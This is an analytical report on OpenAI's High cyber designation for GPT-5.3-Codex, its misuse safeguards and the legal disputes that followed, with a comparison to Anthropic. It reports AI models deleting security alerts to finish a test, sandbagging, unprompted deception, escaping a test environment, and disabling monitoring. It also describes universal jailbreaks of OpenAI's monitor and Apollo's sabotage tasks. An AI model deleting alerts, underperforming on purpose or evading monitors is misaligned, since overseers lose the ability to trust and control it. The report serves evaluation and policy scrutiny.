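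CVE-Bench measures single attempts. The 40 vulnerabilities in *CVE-Bench* (2025) come from real web applications and have severity ratings of at least 9.0 out of 10. These ratings partly reflect how easy a flaw is to exploit, which fits the view of OpenAI's experts that these flaws are relatively straightforward. As in December, OpenAI ran 34 of the 40 challenges three times each.

GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 92 of 102 attempts (90%) and GPT-5.2-Codex in 89 (87%), a difference that could easily be chance. OpenAI calls the two performances comparable, but also takes GPT-5.3-Codex's slightly lower error rate as a possible sign of High capability.

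The benchmark also had a grading problem. Version 1.0, which OpenAI used, accepted a logged SLEEP command (an instruction that makes a database pause) without checking that the database had carried it out. *CyberEvolver* (2026), a paper on self-improving hacking agents, reports that this could overstate performance by 32.5%. The benchmark's developers fixed the problem in version 2.0 using a checklist from *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), an audit of tests for AI agents.

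The size of the error may have been different for OpenAI's models. Any inflation of the score would err on the side of caution, because it would make a model more likely to reach the canary threshold. But it would also make the score a worse measure of the model's consistency.

CVE-Bench also has little room left to show improvement. *CyberEvolver* lists scores of 8% and 10% for the same kind of task in March 2025, less than a year before GPT-5.3-Codex reached 90%. And the benchmark leaves out flaws in operating systems, which OpenAI acknowledges matter more for attacks in general than flaws in web applications.

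### The cyber range

GPT-5.3-Codex improved more clearly on the cyber range, where a model gets 16 attempts at each scenario and passes if at least one succeeds. OpenAI added four scenarios for this release, which makes the overall percentages harder to compare with those of earlier models.

| Model | 11 older scenarios | 4 new scenarios | All 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 9 | 0 | 9 (60%) |
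| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 7 | Not run | 7 (47%) |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 8 | 0 | 8 (53%) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 | 2 | 12 (80%) |

GPT-5.3-Codex solved 80% of the scenarios, against 60% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI had placed below High in November. Its lead was three scenarios, and two of those were new, so it solved only one more of the older scenarios. The lead may still matter, since a harder test can reveal differences that an easier one hides, but the percentages suggest a broader improvement than there was.

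One of GPT-5.2-Codex's passes is doubtful. OpenAI reported in December that the model had solved the Leaked Token scenario by a route the designers had not intended. OpenAI then closed that route, and GPT-5.3-Codex failed the repaired version. Without this pass, GPT-5.2-Codex would have passed 7 of 15 scenarios.

GPT-5.3-Codex's behavior in the scenarios is more informative than the count. In Binary Exploitation, the model has to notice that an internal web server is running a modified program, find a copy of it, reverse-engineer it, and use the findings to break into the server. Earlier models could do this only when OpenAI gave them the memory addresses they needed, but GPT-5.3-Codex did it without that help.

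In another scenario, the model had to control a machine over unreliable connections, which takes a lot of trial and error. OpenAI says GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to do this reliably. In Firewall Evasion, OpenAI had expected the model to look up a vulnerability from 2025 on the web. GPT-5.3-Codex had no web access and found the flaw by probing the service directly.

The model also found weaknesses that OpenAI had accidentally left in the range. In EDR Evasion, named after software that watches computers for signs of intrusion, the model set off so many alerts that the scenario stopped it from finishing. It then found a key in a setup log, used it to enter the system that stored the alerts, deleted them, and captured the flag. After OpenAI removed this weakness, the model tried similar tricks and failed.

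OpenAI recorded EDR Evasion as a failure, whereas Google had counted two unintended shortcuts as successes for Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI's stricter count may understate what the model could do, because real networks also contain accidental weaknesses and OpenAI describes the model's behaviour as realistic.

In other respects, the range overstates the model's ability because it has no human defenders. The model gets 16 attempts at each scenario, so with a 10% chance of success per attempt, it would pass about 81% of the time. On a monitored network, defenders might detect it after the first few failures.

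### Which result tipped the verdict

OpenAI's only stated reason for not classifying GPT-5.2-Codex as High is that it was not consistent enough. CVE-Bench is the test for consistency, so the verdict seems to have formally changed because the score rose from 87% to 90%, or three more successes in 102 attempts. If OpenAI kept the same pass mark, that mark is above 87% and no higher than 90%.

A three-point difference in error rate is a thin basis for such an important distinction. In December, OpenAI argued that a consistent pattern of even occasional mistakes was incompatible with the large-scale attacks that define High. GPT-5.3-Codex still failed one attempt in ten. Any pass mark will separate some models that are almost equally capable, but the argument about mistakes does not justify ruling out High at an error rate of 13% and not at 10%.

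The cyber range results are a better reason for the change. OpenAI calls them a clear step up, and it does not say whether GPT-5.2-Codex had reached the pass mark on that test. GPT-5.3-Codex was also the first model OpenAI directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities. That alone would justify more caution, because earlier models' limitations are weaker evidence about a model trained for the task.

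Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because OpenAI's written account gives no number for any of the three canary thresholds. They also cannot tell whether OpenAI adjusted the range's pass mark when it added harder scenarios. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed 82% of the 11 older scenarios but 60% of all 15. If the pass mark had stayed at 75%, for example, the model would have passed the old range and failed the new one without a change in ability.

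### Contrary evidence from Irregular

The testing company Irregular found much less improvement. It ran a near-final version of GPT-5.3-Codex in OpenAI's own Codex software with web search and up to 1,000 turns per challenge. When the model gave up or asked for hints, Irregular told it to continue. It also reran its challenges on two earlier models for comparison.

| Irregular's category | GPT-5.2-Codex, December | GPT-5.2-Codex, rerun | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.3-Codex |
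|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 79% | 68% | 100% | 86% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 80% | 75% | 80% | 72% |
| Evading detection | 49% | 52% | 53% | 53% |

GPT-5.3-Codex beat GPT-5.2-Codex by 18 percentage points on network attacks, but the general-purpose GPT-5.2 Thinking scored higher than both. GPT-5.3-Codex made little or no progress in the other two categories. The comparison is rough because Irregular ran the older models in its own software. GPT-5.2-Codex's own network score also differed by 11 points between December and the rerun.

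GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the multi-stage scenarios in CyScenarioBench. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reports that the model often made partial progress, for example by identifying a plausible way in, but repeatedly lost coherence between stages or failed to adapt when an early assumption was wrong. OpenAI, by contrast, found that the model sustains coherent progress through multi-step operations. Both findings may be accurate if CyScenarioBench is harder than OpenAI's range.

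Under OpenAI's argument, GPT-5.3-Codex's failure on CyScenarioBench could have justified classifying it below High, because the benchmark tests something very similar to one of the three required skills, automating an attack from start to finish. Google had used a score of 0 out of 13 on simulated full attacks to conclude that Gemini 3 Pro was below its Critical Capability Level (CCL). OpenAI relied on its own cyber range instead.

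That was the more cautious choice, and I think a defensible one even for a reader who trusts Irregular's test more.

A test can be harder than the real attacks it is meant to represent, so a model that passes one test of a skill but fails a harder one may still be dangerous.

Irregular's assessment of how much the model helps people also gives some support to the High designation. Irregular found a notable boost for moderately skilled attackers and useful help for experts on narrow tasks, and judged the model effective at easing bottlenecks when tasks are clearly defined. OpenAI defines High as removing bottlenecks, which is a stronger claim than easing them. But Irregular had expected less from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, when it predicted only limited help for moderately skilled attackers.

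However, Irregular says much the same about GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex, and considers all three models "materially similar". If they are, and OpenAI could not rule out High for GPT-5.3-Codex, then it had weak grounds for ruling out High for GPT-5.2-Codex seven weeks earlier. Irregular describes High as a conservative deployment choice that canary thresholds can trigger, and offers its results as context for that choice.

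The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) supplied evidence in the other direction. According to OpenAI, CAISI used the model to find previously unknown bugs in open and closed source software. The model was still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis and at least 50 million tokens, the fragments of text that models process. OpenAI reports this in its discussion of safeguards, not in its argument for High, although it bears directly on vulnerability discovery. CAISI's security experts took part, so the result is better evidence that the model can assist experts than that it can find vulnerabilities on its own.

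Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on knowledge questions in fields such as biology and chemistry, and in some cases reasoned about avoiding restrictions on its deployment. OpenAI reports no such behaviour in the cyber tests. If it did occur there, the model's failures on CyScenarioBench would be weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, but this would not affect the evidence from the range, where the model could not have broken in without the ability to do so.

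### "Cannot rule out" and "hits High"

OpenAI described the designation less carefully outside the system card. Chief executive Sam Altman announced on X that GPT-5.3-Codex was OpenAI's first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*). A reader of that post would assume the model had shown High capability in tests.

The launch post falls between the two. In it, OpenAI classifies the model as High but says it lacks definitive evidence that the model can automate attacks end to end. This caveat covers only one of the two routes to High, so a reader might conclude that the model qualified by the other, which is automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. In the card, however, OpenAI expresses doubt about whether the model meets the threshold at all. In *Cyber Safety*, a page for users, OpenAI returns to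 the more careful phrase "treating as High".

Most press coverage simplified the classification. The Decoder reported that the model was the first OpenAI had classified as a High cybersecurity risk. Goldman quoted the caveat from the launch post, but wrote that OpenAI chose the designation because it believed the model was good enough to meaningfully enable real-world harm.

Whether a model has been shown to be High or only might be hardly matters for safeguards, because OpenAI intends to apply the same protections in both cases. The distinction matters more when people compare models. Google found Gemini 3 Pro below its CCL, while OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High. Someone who reads "High" as a measured result might think OpenAI's model was far more dangerous, when much of the difference could come from how each company handled uncertainty.

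OpenAI soon extended the treatment beyond its specialised programming models. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, published on 5 March 2026, describes GPT-5.4 Thinking as the company's first general-purpose model with mitigations for High cyber capability.

### Praise for the rule and a dispute about autonomy

Some of OpenAI's critics welcomed the decision. The blogger thezvi, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, praised the company for accepting his long-standing argument that a developer should treat a model as High unless it knows otherwise. But he objected that OpenAI did not apply the same principle to the model's autonomy.

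This objection concerns the requirement in OpenAI's framework that a model with High cyber capability have safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. The worry is that a model skilled at hacking might sabotage the company's research or copy itself to outside computers.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 10 February that the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. The group argued that this broke SB 53, a California law in force since January that requires major AI developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. Violations can lead to fines, potentially of millions of dollars.

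OpenAI denied the accusation. It said it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability is combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It also said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated such autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged in the card that the framework's wording was ambiguous and promised to clarify it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

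OpenAI's reading makes some practical sense, because a model that cannot pursue a goal for long would struggle to sabotage research or escape. But OpenAI clarified the rule in the same document that relies on the new reading, which invites suspicion. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI could have revised the framework before the release.

Even on OpenAI's reading, the standard of proof is inconsistent. OpenAI treated the model as High in cyber capability because it could not show that the model fell short of that level, but treated it as below the relevant level for autonomy because it had no evidence that the model reached it. OpenAI also admits that it has no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy and relies on substitutes such as Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work.

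The evidence on autonomy was mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, up from 64.0% for GPT-5.2-Codex, and OpenAI advertised this as an industry record. OpenAI also says the cyber range results suggest "improved long-horizon autonomy". Irregular's finding that the model lost coherence over several stages supports OpenAI's conclusion. But a developer applying the "cannot rule out" rule to this evidence would probably have treated the model as autonomous too.

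Thezvi thought the possible fines were too small to influence a release, and noted that the law punishes OpenAI for making good commitments and being honest about not having met them. If declaring a model High as a precaution creates legal duties that a company is not ready to meet, the company has a reason to raise its thresholds or promise less in its framework. The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

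The dispute returned in July 2026, after two OpenAI models more capable than GPT-5.3-Codex broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, saw clear long-range autonomy in that attack and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). The attack shows why a missing test for autonomy was a poor reason to postpone the safeguards, although it does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier.

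## The safeguards switched on for GPT-5.3-Codex

Once OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, its framework required the company to protect the model against theft and have safeguards against misuse in place before release. Any logged-in user could still access the model's advanced cyber abilities, and OpenAI relied largely on monitoring how people used them.

OpenAI announced few new safeguards against theft of the model's weights. The system card's passage on this refers to ChatGPT agent, a product from July 2025, and lists general measures such as access controls, monitoring and an insider-risk team. The safeguards against misuse were more elaborate.

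### Three kinds of request

OpenAI designed these safeguards to counter skilled attackers who run sustained campaigns, such as espionage or the disruption of essential services, building their own tools and adapting as they go. Everyday cybercrime such as phishing, simple malware and opportunistic ransomware falls outside this threat model, though OpenAI's usage policies prohibit it too.

The company then sorted cyber requests into three categories. Two are "dual use", meaning the same help can serve a defender or an attacker.

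| Category | What it covers | How OpenAI treats it |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk dual use | Legitimate or educational security work that could plausibly support an attack | The model helps fully |
| High-risk dual use | Complex exploitation, automated vulnerability research, large-scale scanning, or offensive tools aimed at hardened systems, without theft or damage | The model holds back the riskiest detail; people who often need this help must verify their identity |
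| Harmful action | Unauthorised or destructive acts on other people's systems, such as stealing passwords or deploying malware | The model refuses or steers the user away |

OpenAI's descriptions of how it treats high-risk dual use are hard to reconcile. The company says it trained the model to withhold high-risk information, but also that logged-in users have the advanced capabilities by default. It describes a monitor that blocks high-risk content and one that sends only "some high-risk traffic" to a weaker model. The most likely reading is that ordinary users could get much of this help but risked losing it if they asked often or looked suspicious.

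### Refusals, monitoring and enforcement

OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse harmful actions and to give "safe completions" to high-risk requests, answering as helpfully as possible without the dangerous parts. OpenAI tested this on real and synthetic conversations, some harmless and some forbidden. The model followed the policy more often than GPT-5.2-Codex did. Compared with GPT-5.2 Thinking, it followed the policy slightly less often but was more helpful with legitimate work.

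Training is a limited safeguard because a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" looks the same whether or not the user owns the code. OpenAI therefore added a two-stage monitor, modelled on the one it had built for biology. A fast classifier first decides whether a piece of text concerns cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model, the Safety Reasoner, assigns the text to a category. The monitor covers users' prompts, the model's answers and the commands the model issues to its tools.

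OpenAI explains on its Cyber Safety page that it may pass a request to GPT-5.2 when the monitor detects high-risk use. It is unclear how much protection this adds. GPT-5.3-Codex outperformed GPT-5.2 Thinking on OpenAI's cyber range, so an attacker would lose some capability in the switch. But it did not outperform the older model in any of Irregular's three categories of challenge, which suggests the loss might be very small.

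OpenAI also counts strikes against each account for suspicious activity. Human experts review the more serious cases, and the company can warn a user, restrict access to the advanced cyber capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. This layer fits the threat model better than the monitor alone because a single message rarely reveals a campaign. If someone asks how to map a network on Monday and how to move a large database on Thursday, each request looks ordinary without the account's history.

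Many people would use the model through other companies' products. For the model's later release to software developers, OpenAI planned to let those companies attach an identifier to each of their users, so that OpenAI could act against one abusive user without cutting off the whole business.

### What the monitor caught and missed

OpenAI measured the Safety Reasoner's recall (the share of dangerous messages it flags) and precision (the share of its flags that are correct) on test cases that cybersecurity experts had labelled by hand.

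| Text checked | Recall | Precision | Misses per 100 dangerous messages | False alarms per 100 flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% | 22 | 63 |
| The model's responses | 88.8% | 24.1% | 11 | 76 |

The cases were deliberately hard. They included jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version of the monitor and requests on the border between low and high risk. OpenAI also tuned the monitor to catch as much as possible and accepted that it would sometimes interfere with low-risk work.

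The share of flagged prompts that are harmless could be higher or lower in ordinary use than the 63 in 100 found in the test. That share depends on how common dangerous messages are and on how closely the harmless ones resemble them, and the test set differs from ordinary traffic on both counts. Suppose one message in 1,000 is dangerous and the monitor still catches 77.8% of those. If it wrongly flags 1% of the harmless messages, about 93 of every 100 flags are false alarms, and if it wrongly flags 0.1%, about 56 are.

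The recall figures probably understate how easy it is to catch clumsy attackers. But capable attackers will produce hard cases on purpose, so the hard test is relevant for them.

The monitor can flag a dangerous exchange at the prompt or at the response. If misses at the two points were independent, only about 2.5% of such exchanges would escape both checks. They are unlikely to be independent, because wording that disguises the purpose of a question may also disguise the purpose of the answer. The Safety Reasoner also checks only what the first classifier flags. OpenAI set that classifier to recognise at least 90% of cybersecurity content, so up to 10% could pass without reaching the Safety Reasoner.

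### Six universal jailbreaks and 132 misses

OpenAI then paid people to try to defeat the monitor in two red-teaming campaigns, which took 3,526 hours in total. The campaigns used earlier models, with the Safety Reasoner set to block everything it classified as high-risk or harmful. That setting appears stricter than the one most users had at launch.

In the first campaign, red teamers looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests rather than one. They spent 1,375 hours and submitted 21 attempts. Six worked on all six of OpenAI's test requests, and another 14 worked on at least four. In the second campaign, which took 2,151 hours, they looked for individual messages that the monitor should have blocked. They filed 279 reports, and expert reviewers confirmed 132 misses.

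The 132 misses do not give an error rate, because the red teamers were searching for failures and nobody counted the dangerous messages that the monitor handled correctly. They do show that failures were not scarce, since each confirmed miss took about 16 hours of work on average.

A complete universal jailbreak took an average of about 229 hours, or nearly six weeks of full-time work for one person. OpenAI noticed that more skilled groups found universal jailbreaks sooner, while less skilled groups spent longer and reported none. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, developed one in about ten hours against a model with the monitor set to block. With repeated attempts, it got forbidden answers to most of the test requests OpenAI had supplied.

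OpenAI concluded that the monitor still needed hardening, but that the jailbreaks were no reason to delay the release. It promised to fix the weaknesses over time.

### Why OpenAI judged the risk low enough

The framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and the Safety Advisory Group found that these did. The group based its finding on a confidential report, which OpenAI says contains details that could help attackers. OpenAI publicly gave three reasons for accepting the risk of undiscovered universal jailbreaks: they are hard to find, people who find one still face detection and enforcement, and OpenAI can quickly fix any that become public.

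The claim about difficulty is the weakest. The British institute spent ten hours, which the kind of group in OpenAI's threat model could easily spare. The institute's testers had worked with several earlier OpenAI models, which must have helped, but a well-resourced attacker could gain much of the same experience by using the products.

Detection after a successful jailbreak is more plausible, though it relies partly on the component that the jailbreak has just defeated. The account also produces other evidence, because an attacker usually fails several times before finding a method that works, and a long campaign needs many more messages, any of which might be flagged. But if most flags are false, a real attacker's account may sit in a review queue behind those of security staff doing legitimate work. OpenAI acknowledges this "needle-in-a-haystack" problem. The attacker may need only enough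 time to obtain one working exploit, which they would keep even if the account were banned.

Quick repair works against jailbreaks that people post online or report through OpenAI's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. It helps least against criminal groups and intelligence services, the attackers OpenAI worries about most, because they have good reason to keep their methods secret.

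Some attackers could avoid needing a jailbreak by splitting a campaign into small steps that each look low-risk and getting the model's help with every one. OpenAI calls this "mosaic decomposition", lists it among the remaining risks and says it is under-studied. Detecting the pattern would require reviewing the whole account, and a careful attacker could spread the steps over several accounts. OpenAI also admits that its identity checks could fail and that banned users could return under new names.

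The release has a better defence than the three published reasons. OpenAI did not know whether GPT-5.3-Codex was High, skilled attackers may gain least from it because they already have good tools, and OpenAI expected other developers to have similarly capable models soon, including some that anyone could download and run without a monitor. On those assumptions, making misuse harder while defenders catch up is a sensible aim. But the first assumption is hard to reconcile with a precautionary designation. If a developer applies High safeguards because it cannot rule out High capability, it should judge those safeguards against the attacker that a High model would help. The published tests show that the safeguards would slow such an attacker down, but not that they would stop one.

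### The cost to defenders and the access programme

OpenAI warned that its mitigations might affect developers and security professionals while it adjusted its rules and classifiers. It expected them to affect only "a very small portion of traffic" and was still improving the notices users see in the product.

Rerouting a very small share of all traffic can affect a large share of one profession's work. In a hypothetical example, 1 request in 200 concerns advanced security testing, and OpenAI reroutes half of those to a weaker model. That is only 0.25% of all traffic, but a penetration tester, who attacks clients' systems with their permission, would lose the better model for half of their advanced testing requests. The rerouting would also affect the people OpenAI most wants to help.

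OpenAI's remedy was Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets people who verify their identity keep using high-risk dual-use capabilities for work such as penetration testing, malware analysis and vulnerability research. A separate invitation-only programme offered some security teams more capable or more permissive models. OpenAI also committed $10 million in credits for its models, aimed at teams with a record of finding and fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

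Membership does not permit harmful action. OpenAI continues to monitor participants and can revoke access for those who often ask for help with harmful actions. These restrictions limit what a criminal gains by joining, but a legitimate tester may still be refused help when a job calls for a complete, chained attack on a client's system.

OpenAI changed the programme within months. It began with automated identity checks, and OpenAI later added tiers for people willing to authenticate themselves as cyber defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Individuals can verify their own identity, companies can request access for a team, and existing members can apply for a higher tier. On 17 April, Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches Trusted Access for Cyber with major names* that OpenAI had named the first organisations taking part,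 including security researchers, software security groups and large companies.

The tiers address a weakness of the first version. An automated passport check identifies the user, which deters some abuse because OpenAI can trace them, but it does not establish what they do for a living. A tier that requires proof of defensive work gives better evidence of that, although even a security professional can attack a system without permission. Closer vetting also favours people with an employer or a public record over students and unpaid maintainers of open-source software, who may have equally good reasons to request access but much less evidence to offer.

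### Internal use and the SB 53 complaint

All these measures concern outsiders, but The Midas Project's SB 53 complaint was about large-scale internal use. For such use, the framework requires safeguards against a High model's own misbehaviour. OpenAI called the wording of this rule ambiguous and maintained that the rule applied only to models with long-range autonomy.

OpenAI had begun monitoring its internally deployed models about five months before the release, and had since extended the monitoring to all internal use of Codex through standard tools. However, the monitoring happens after the fact, and OpenAI concedes that it cannot prevent harm, or stop a model from undermining other safeguards, well enough to satisfy a formal safeguards report on internal use. If the Midas Project read the rule correctly, that concession strongly supports its case.

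OpenAI also could not easily have argued that its internal use was small. In the launch post, it describes how its team used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to improve the training of later versions and support their deployment. Sabotage by a model would be most worrying in these activities.

Apollo Research instructed GPT-5.3-Codex to compromise another model, for instance by training a hidden weakness into it. Taking the best of ten attempts, GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. GPT-5.3-Codex also did better than human experts in machine learning. Apollo noted that such gains may weaken safety arguments that rest mainly on a model being unable to do harm.

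The tasks were short and ran in a simple, sealed environment, and Apollo had told the model to commit sabotage. They did not test whether the model could hide the damage under realistic monitoring. Apollo also found that the model sometimes deceived people without being told to, but rarely. So the results do not contradict OpenAI's view that the model was unlikely to sabotage its research. But they suggest that the model had much of the technical skill to do so, which left OpenAI's case dependent on the model's low tendency to sabotage and its limited ability to sustain long tasks.

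An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed that the model showed no long-range autonomy. The Midas Project answered that the company could not prove this, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A company may choose its own safety plan and change it later, as long as it follows the plan and describes it honestly.

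The law firm Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation. The state's attorney general enforces the law. According to another law firm, O'Melveny, large developers must also report regularly to California's Office of Emergency Services on catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. The state may therefore know more about OpenAI's internal safeguards than the public does.

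No public outcome of the complaint is known. By August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules and had asked California to strengthen SB 53. The law's disclosure and enforcement rules had not covered the attack, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, which cites Politico.

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under the state's Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance. The case concerns later models and does not settle the Midas Project's allegation. Bonta accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state is asking for $2,500 per proven violation, far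 below SB 53's maximum, along with court orders and the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

One of the allegations directly concerns the weakness OpenAI admitted in February. Bonta notes that OpenAI reported in October that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the state was singling the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on the claims.

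## How Anthropic handled cyber results for its Claude models

Anthropic's safety framework had no threshold for cyber capability. The company judged each set of cyber results as it came in, whereas OpenAI and Google compared each model with a written definition. In February 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 with extra safeguards, and in April it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public, although its framework required neither step.

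### Cyber operations in the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force from May 2025, sets capability thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and for the automation of AI research, with required safeguards for each threshold. For example, Anthropic must apply its ASL-3 protections if a model can significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use a CBRN weapon.

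Version 2.2 also has a precautionary rule that requires Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it can show that the model is far enough below it. OpenAI applied much the same burden of proof to GPT-5.3-Codex.

This rule did not apply to cyber. "Cyber Operations" was the only entry on Anthropic's separate list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, but for which it had not yet settled the threshold or the safeguards. The entry covered the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", for instance by finding new chains of zero-day exploits or running large intrusions that are hard to detect.

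Anthropic promised to consult experts, to test models before or after release, and to document notable results. It also promised to consider tiered access or a phased release for models with advanced cyber capabilities. These promises did not require Anthropic to release any model with extra protection, whatever the tests showed.

Anthropic said it was waiting to set a cyber threshold because, by the time models had these capabilities, there might be evidence that a stricter standard was unnecessary, perhaps because defenders would benefit from the same capabilities. That doubt was fair in 2025, though OpenAI and Google faced the same uncertainty and still wrote cyber thresholds. Anthropic said it aimed to work out the threshold for a future version of the policy.

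Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, has no cyber threshold and no longer includes an entry on cyber operations. It has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems with the opportunity to commit high-stakes sabotage, and one for automated research. Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months that covers at least these four threats. It can also discuss cyber in these reports but does not have to.

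So a cyber result could not by itself require a safeguard under either version. It could matter indirectly, for example if a model's hacking skills made sabotage inside an AI company more plausible. Anthropic (2026) describes three further updates in its log of changes to the policy, the last being version 3.3 on 26 May, and mentions no cyber threshold in any of them.

The omission may stem from how Anthropic defines catastrophic risk. Version 3.0 concerns the most severe harms, such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Few cyberattacks would come close to that, and even one that met OpenAI's standard of hundreds of billions of dollars in damage might fall short. But Anthropic has not offered this explanation, and one of its threat models for cyber involves catastrophic attacks. Anthropic also has rules outside the policy, in separate documents on complying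 with laws such as California's SB 53.

### Precaution without a threshold

A developer can make a precautionary designation only if it has already defined a level of ability in writing, along with the safeguards for that level. If it then cannot rule out that a model has reached the level, it applies those safeguards. OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached its High level, so it applied the safeguards for High.

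Without a threshold, Anthropic's staff had no defined level of capability to rule out. They could doubt whether a model was safe to release, but the policy did not specify how much danger was too much or what to do about it. Precaution in this setting means acting on serious but inconclusive evidence. Because staff choose the measures case by case, they may take stronger measures than a threshold would require, or none.

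Anthropic had become less confident in thresholds generally. Anthropic (2026) explains in its announcement of version 3.0 that several models had clearly approached its existing thresholds, but tests could not settle whether they had crossed them. In biology, its models did well enough on most quick tests that the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those scores were not enough to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended.

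In such cases Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway. It had also hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade other companies and governments to act, but was disappointed, because its own uncertainty made its public case weak. Leaving cyber without a threshold did not avoid that problem. With a threshold, a company can at least tell the public which ability it could not rule out.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the saturated tests

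Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, shortly before replacing version 2.2 of the policy. The model's *System Card* (2026) gives results for capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs) in five categories, with 30 attempts per challenge.

| Category | What the model has to do | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Web | Find and exploit flaws in web applications | 13 of 13 |
| Cryptography | Break flawed ciphers and security protocols | 16 of 18 |
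| Remote exploitation | Take control of insecure software on another machine | 5 of 7 |
| Reverse engineering | Work out what a compiled program does and find its weak points | 6 of 6 |
| Network | Explore a network and exploit several machines on it | 5 of 5 |

That makes 45 of 49. The totals do not match Anthropic's descriptions of the categories, which mention, for instance, 15 web challenges and 4 network challenges. Anthropic does not explain the difference.

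Some of these challenges come from Cybench, a public set of 40 CTFs from four competitions, of which Anthropic ran 37. Opus 4.6 succeeded in 93% of single attempts, compared with 79% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.6 solved every challenge within 30 attempts. On CyberGym, where a model must reproduce known vulnerabilities in real open-source software, it succeeded in 66% of single attempts.

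Anthropic concluded that the model had "saturated all of our current cyber evaluations" and that the company could no longer use them to track progress. The claim of saturation is right for Cybench but overstated for CyberGym, where the model still failed a third of the time. Two months later, CyberGym scores again improved by a large margin.

Opus 4.6 did not quite saturate the remote-exploitation challenges either, failing two of the seven even with 30 attempts. Anthropic considers these challenges useful for ruling out risk, because a model without the skills they test is unlikely to carry out operations alone or help experts much. Anthropic did not rely on the two failures to rule out risk, though a developer with a threshold to stay under might have.

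Anthropic treats the network challenges as key indicators of catastrophic risk because they come closest to a real operation. But it rates one as easy and three as medium, which means that a skilled person would need at most about four hours. Solving all of them doesn't show whether a model could take over a company's network.

Other evidence mattered more. Anthropic's testers saw signs of abilities the company had expected only in later models, though it does not describe them. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, spent a week testing the model, which worked alone on hundreds of challenges and also assisted security experts. This work uncovered new vulnerabilities in open and closed source software, much as CAISI's work with GPT-5.3-Codex had.

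Anthropic also had evidence of real attacks. It had recently disrupted both a criminal group that used AI models for extortion and a spying campaign, partly automated by AI, that it attributed to a state-sponsored group. Benchmark scores would not have revealed either operation. However, Opus 4.6 failed many of the hardest tasks Anthropic set it.

Anthropic judged that the model had "meaningfully improved cyber capabilities" that could help both attackers and defenders. It therefore added probes, which are lightweight detectors, to spot misuse faster, and expanded the actions it could take in response. It might also block traffic it judged malicious in real time, which it expected to cause some friction for legitimate researchers. The company released the model under its ASL-3 standard, but the deployment part of that standard mainly concerns chemical and biological weapons.

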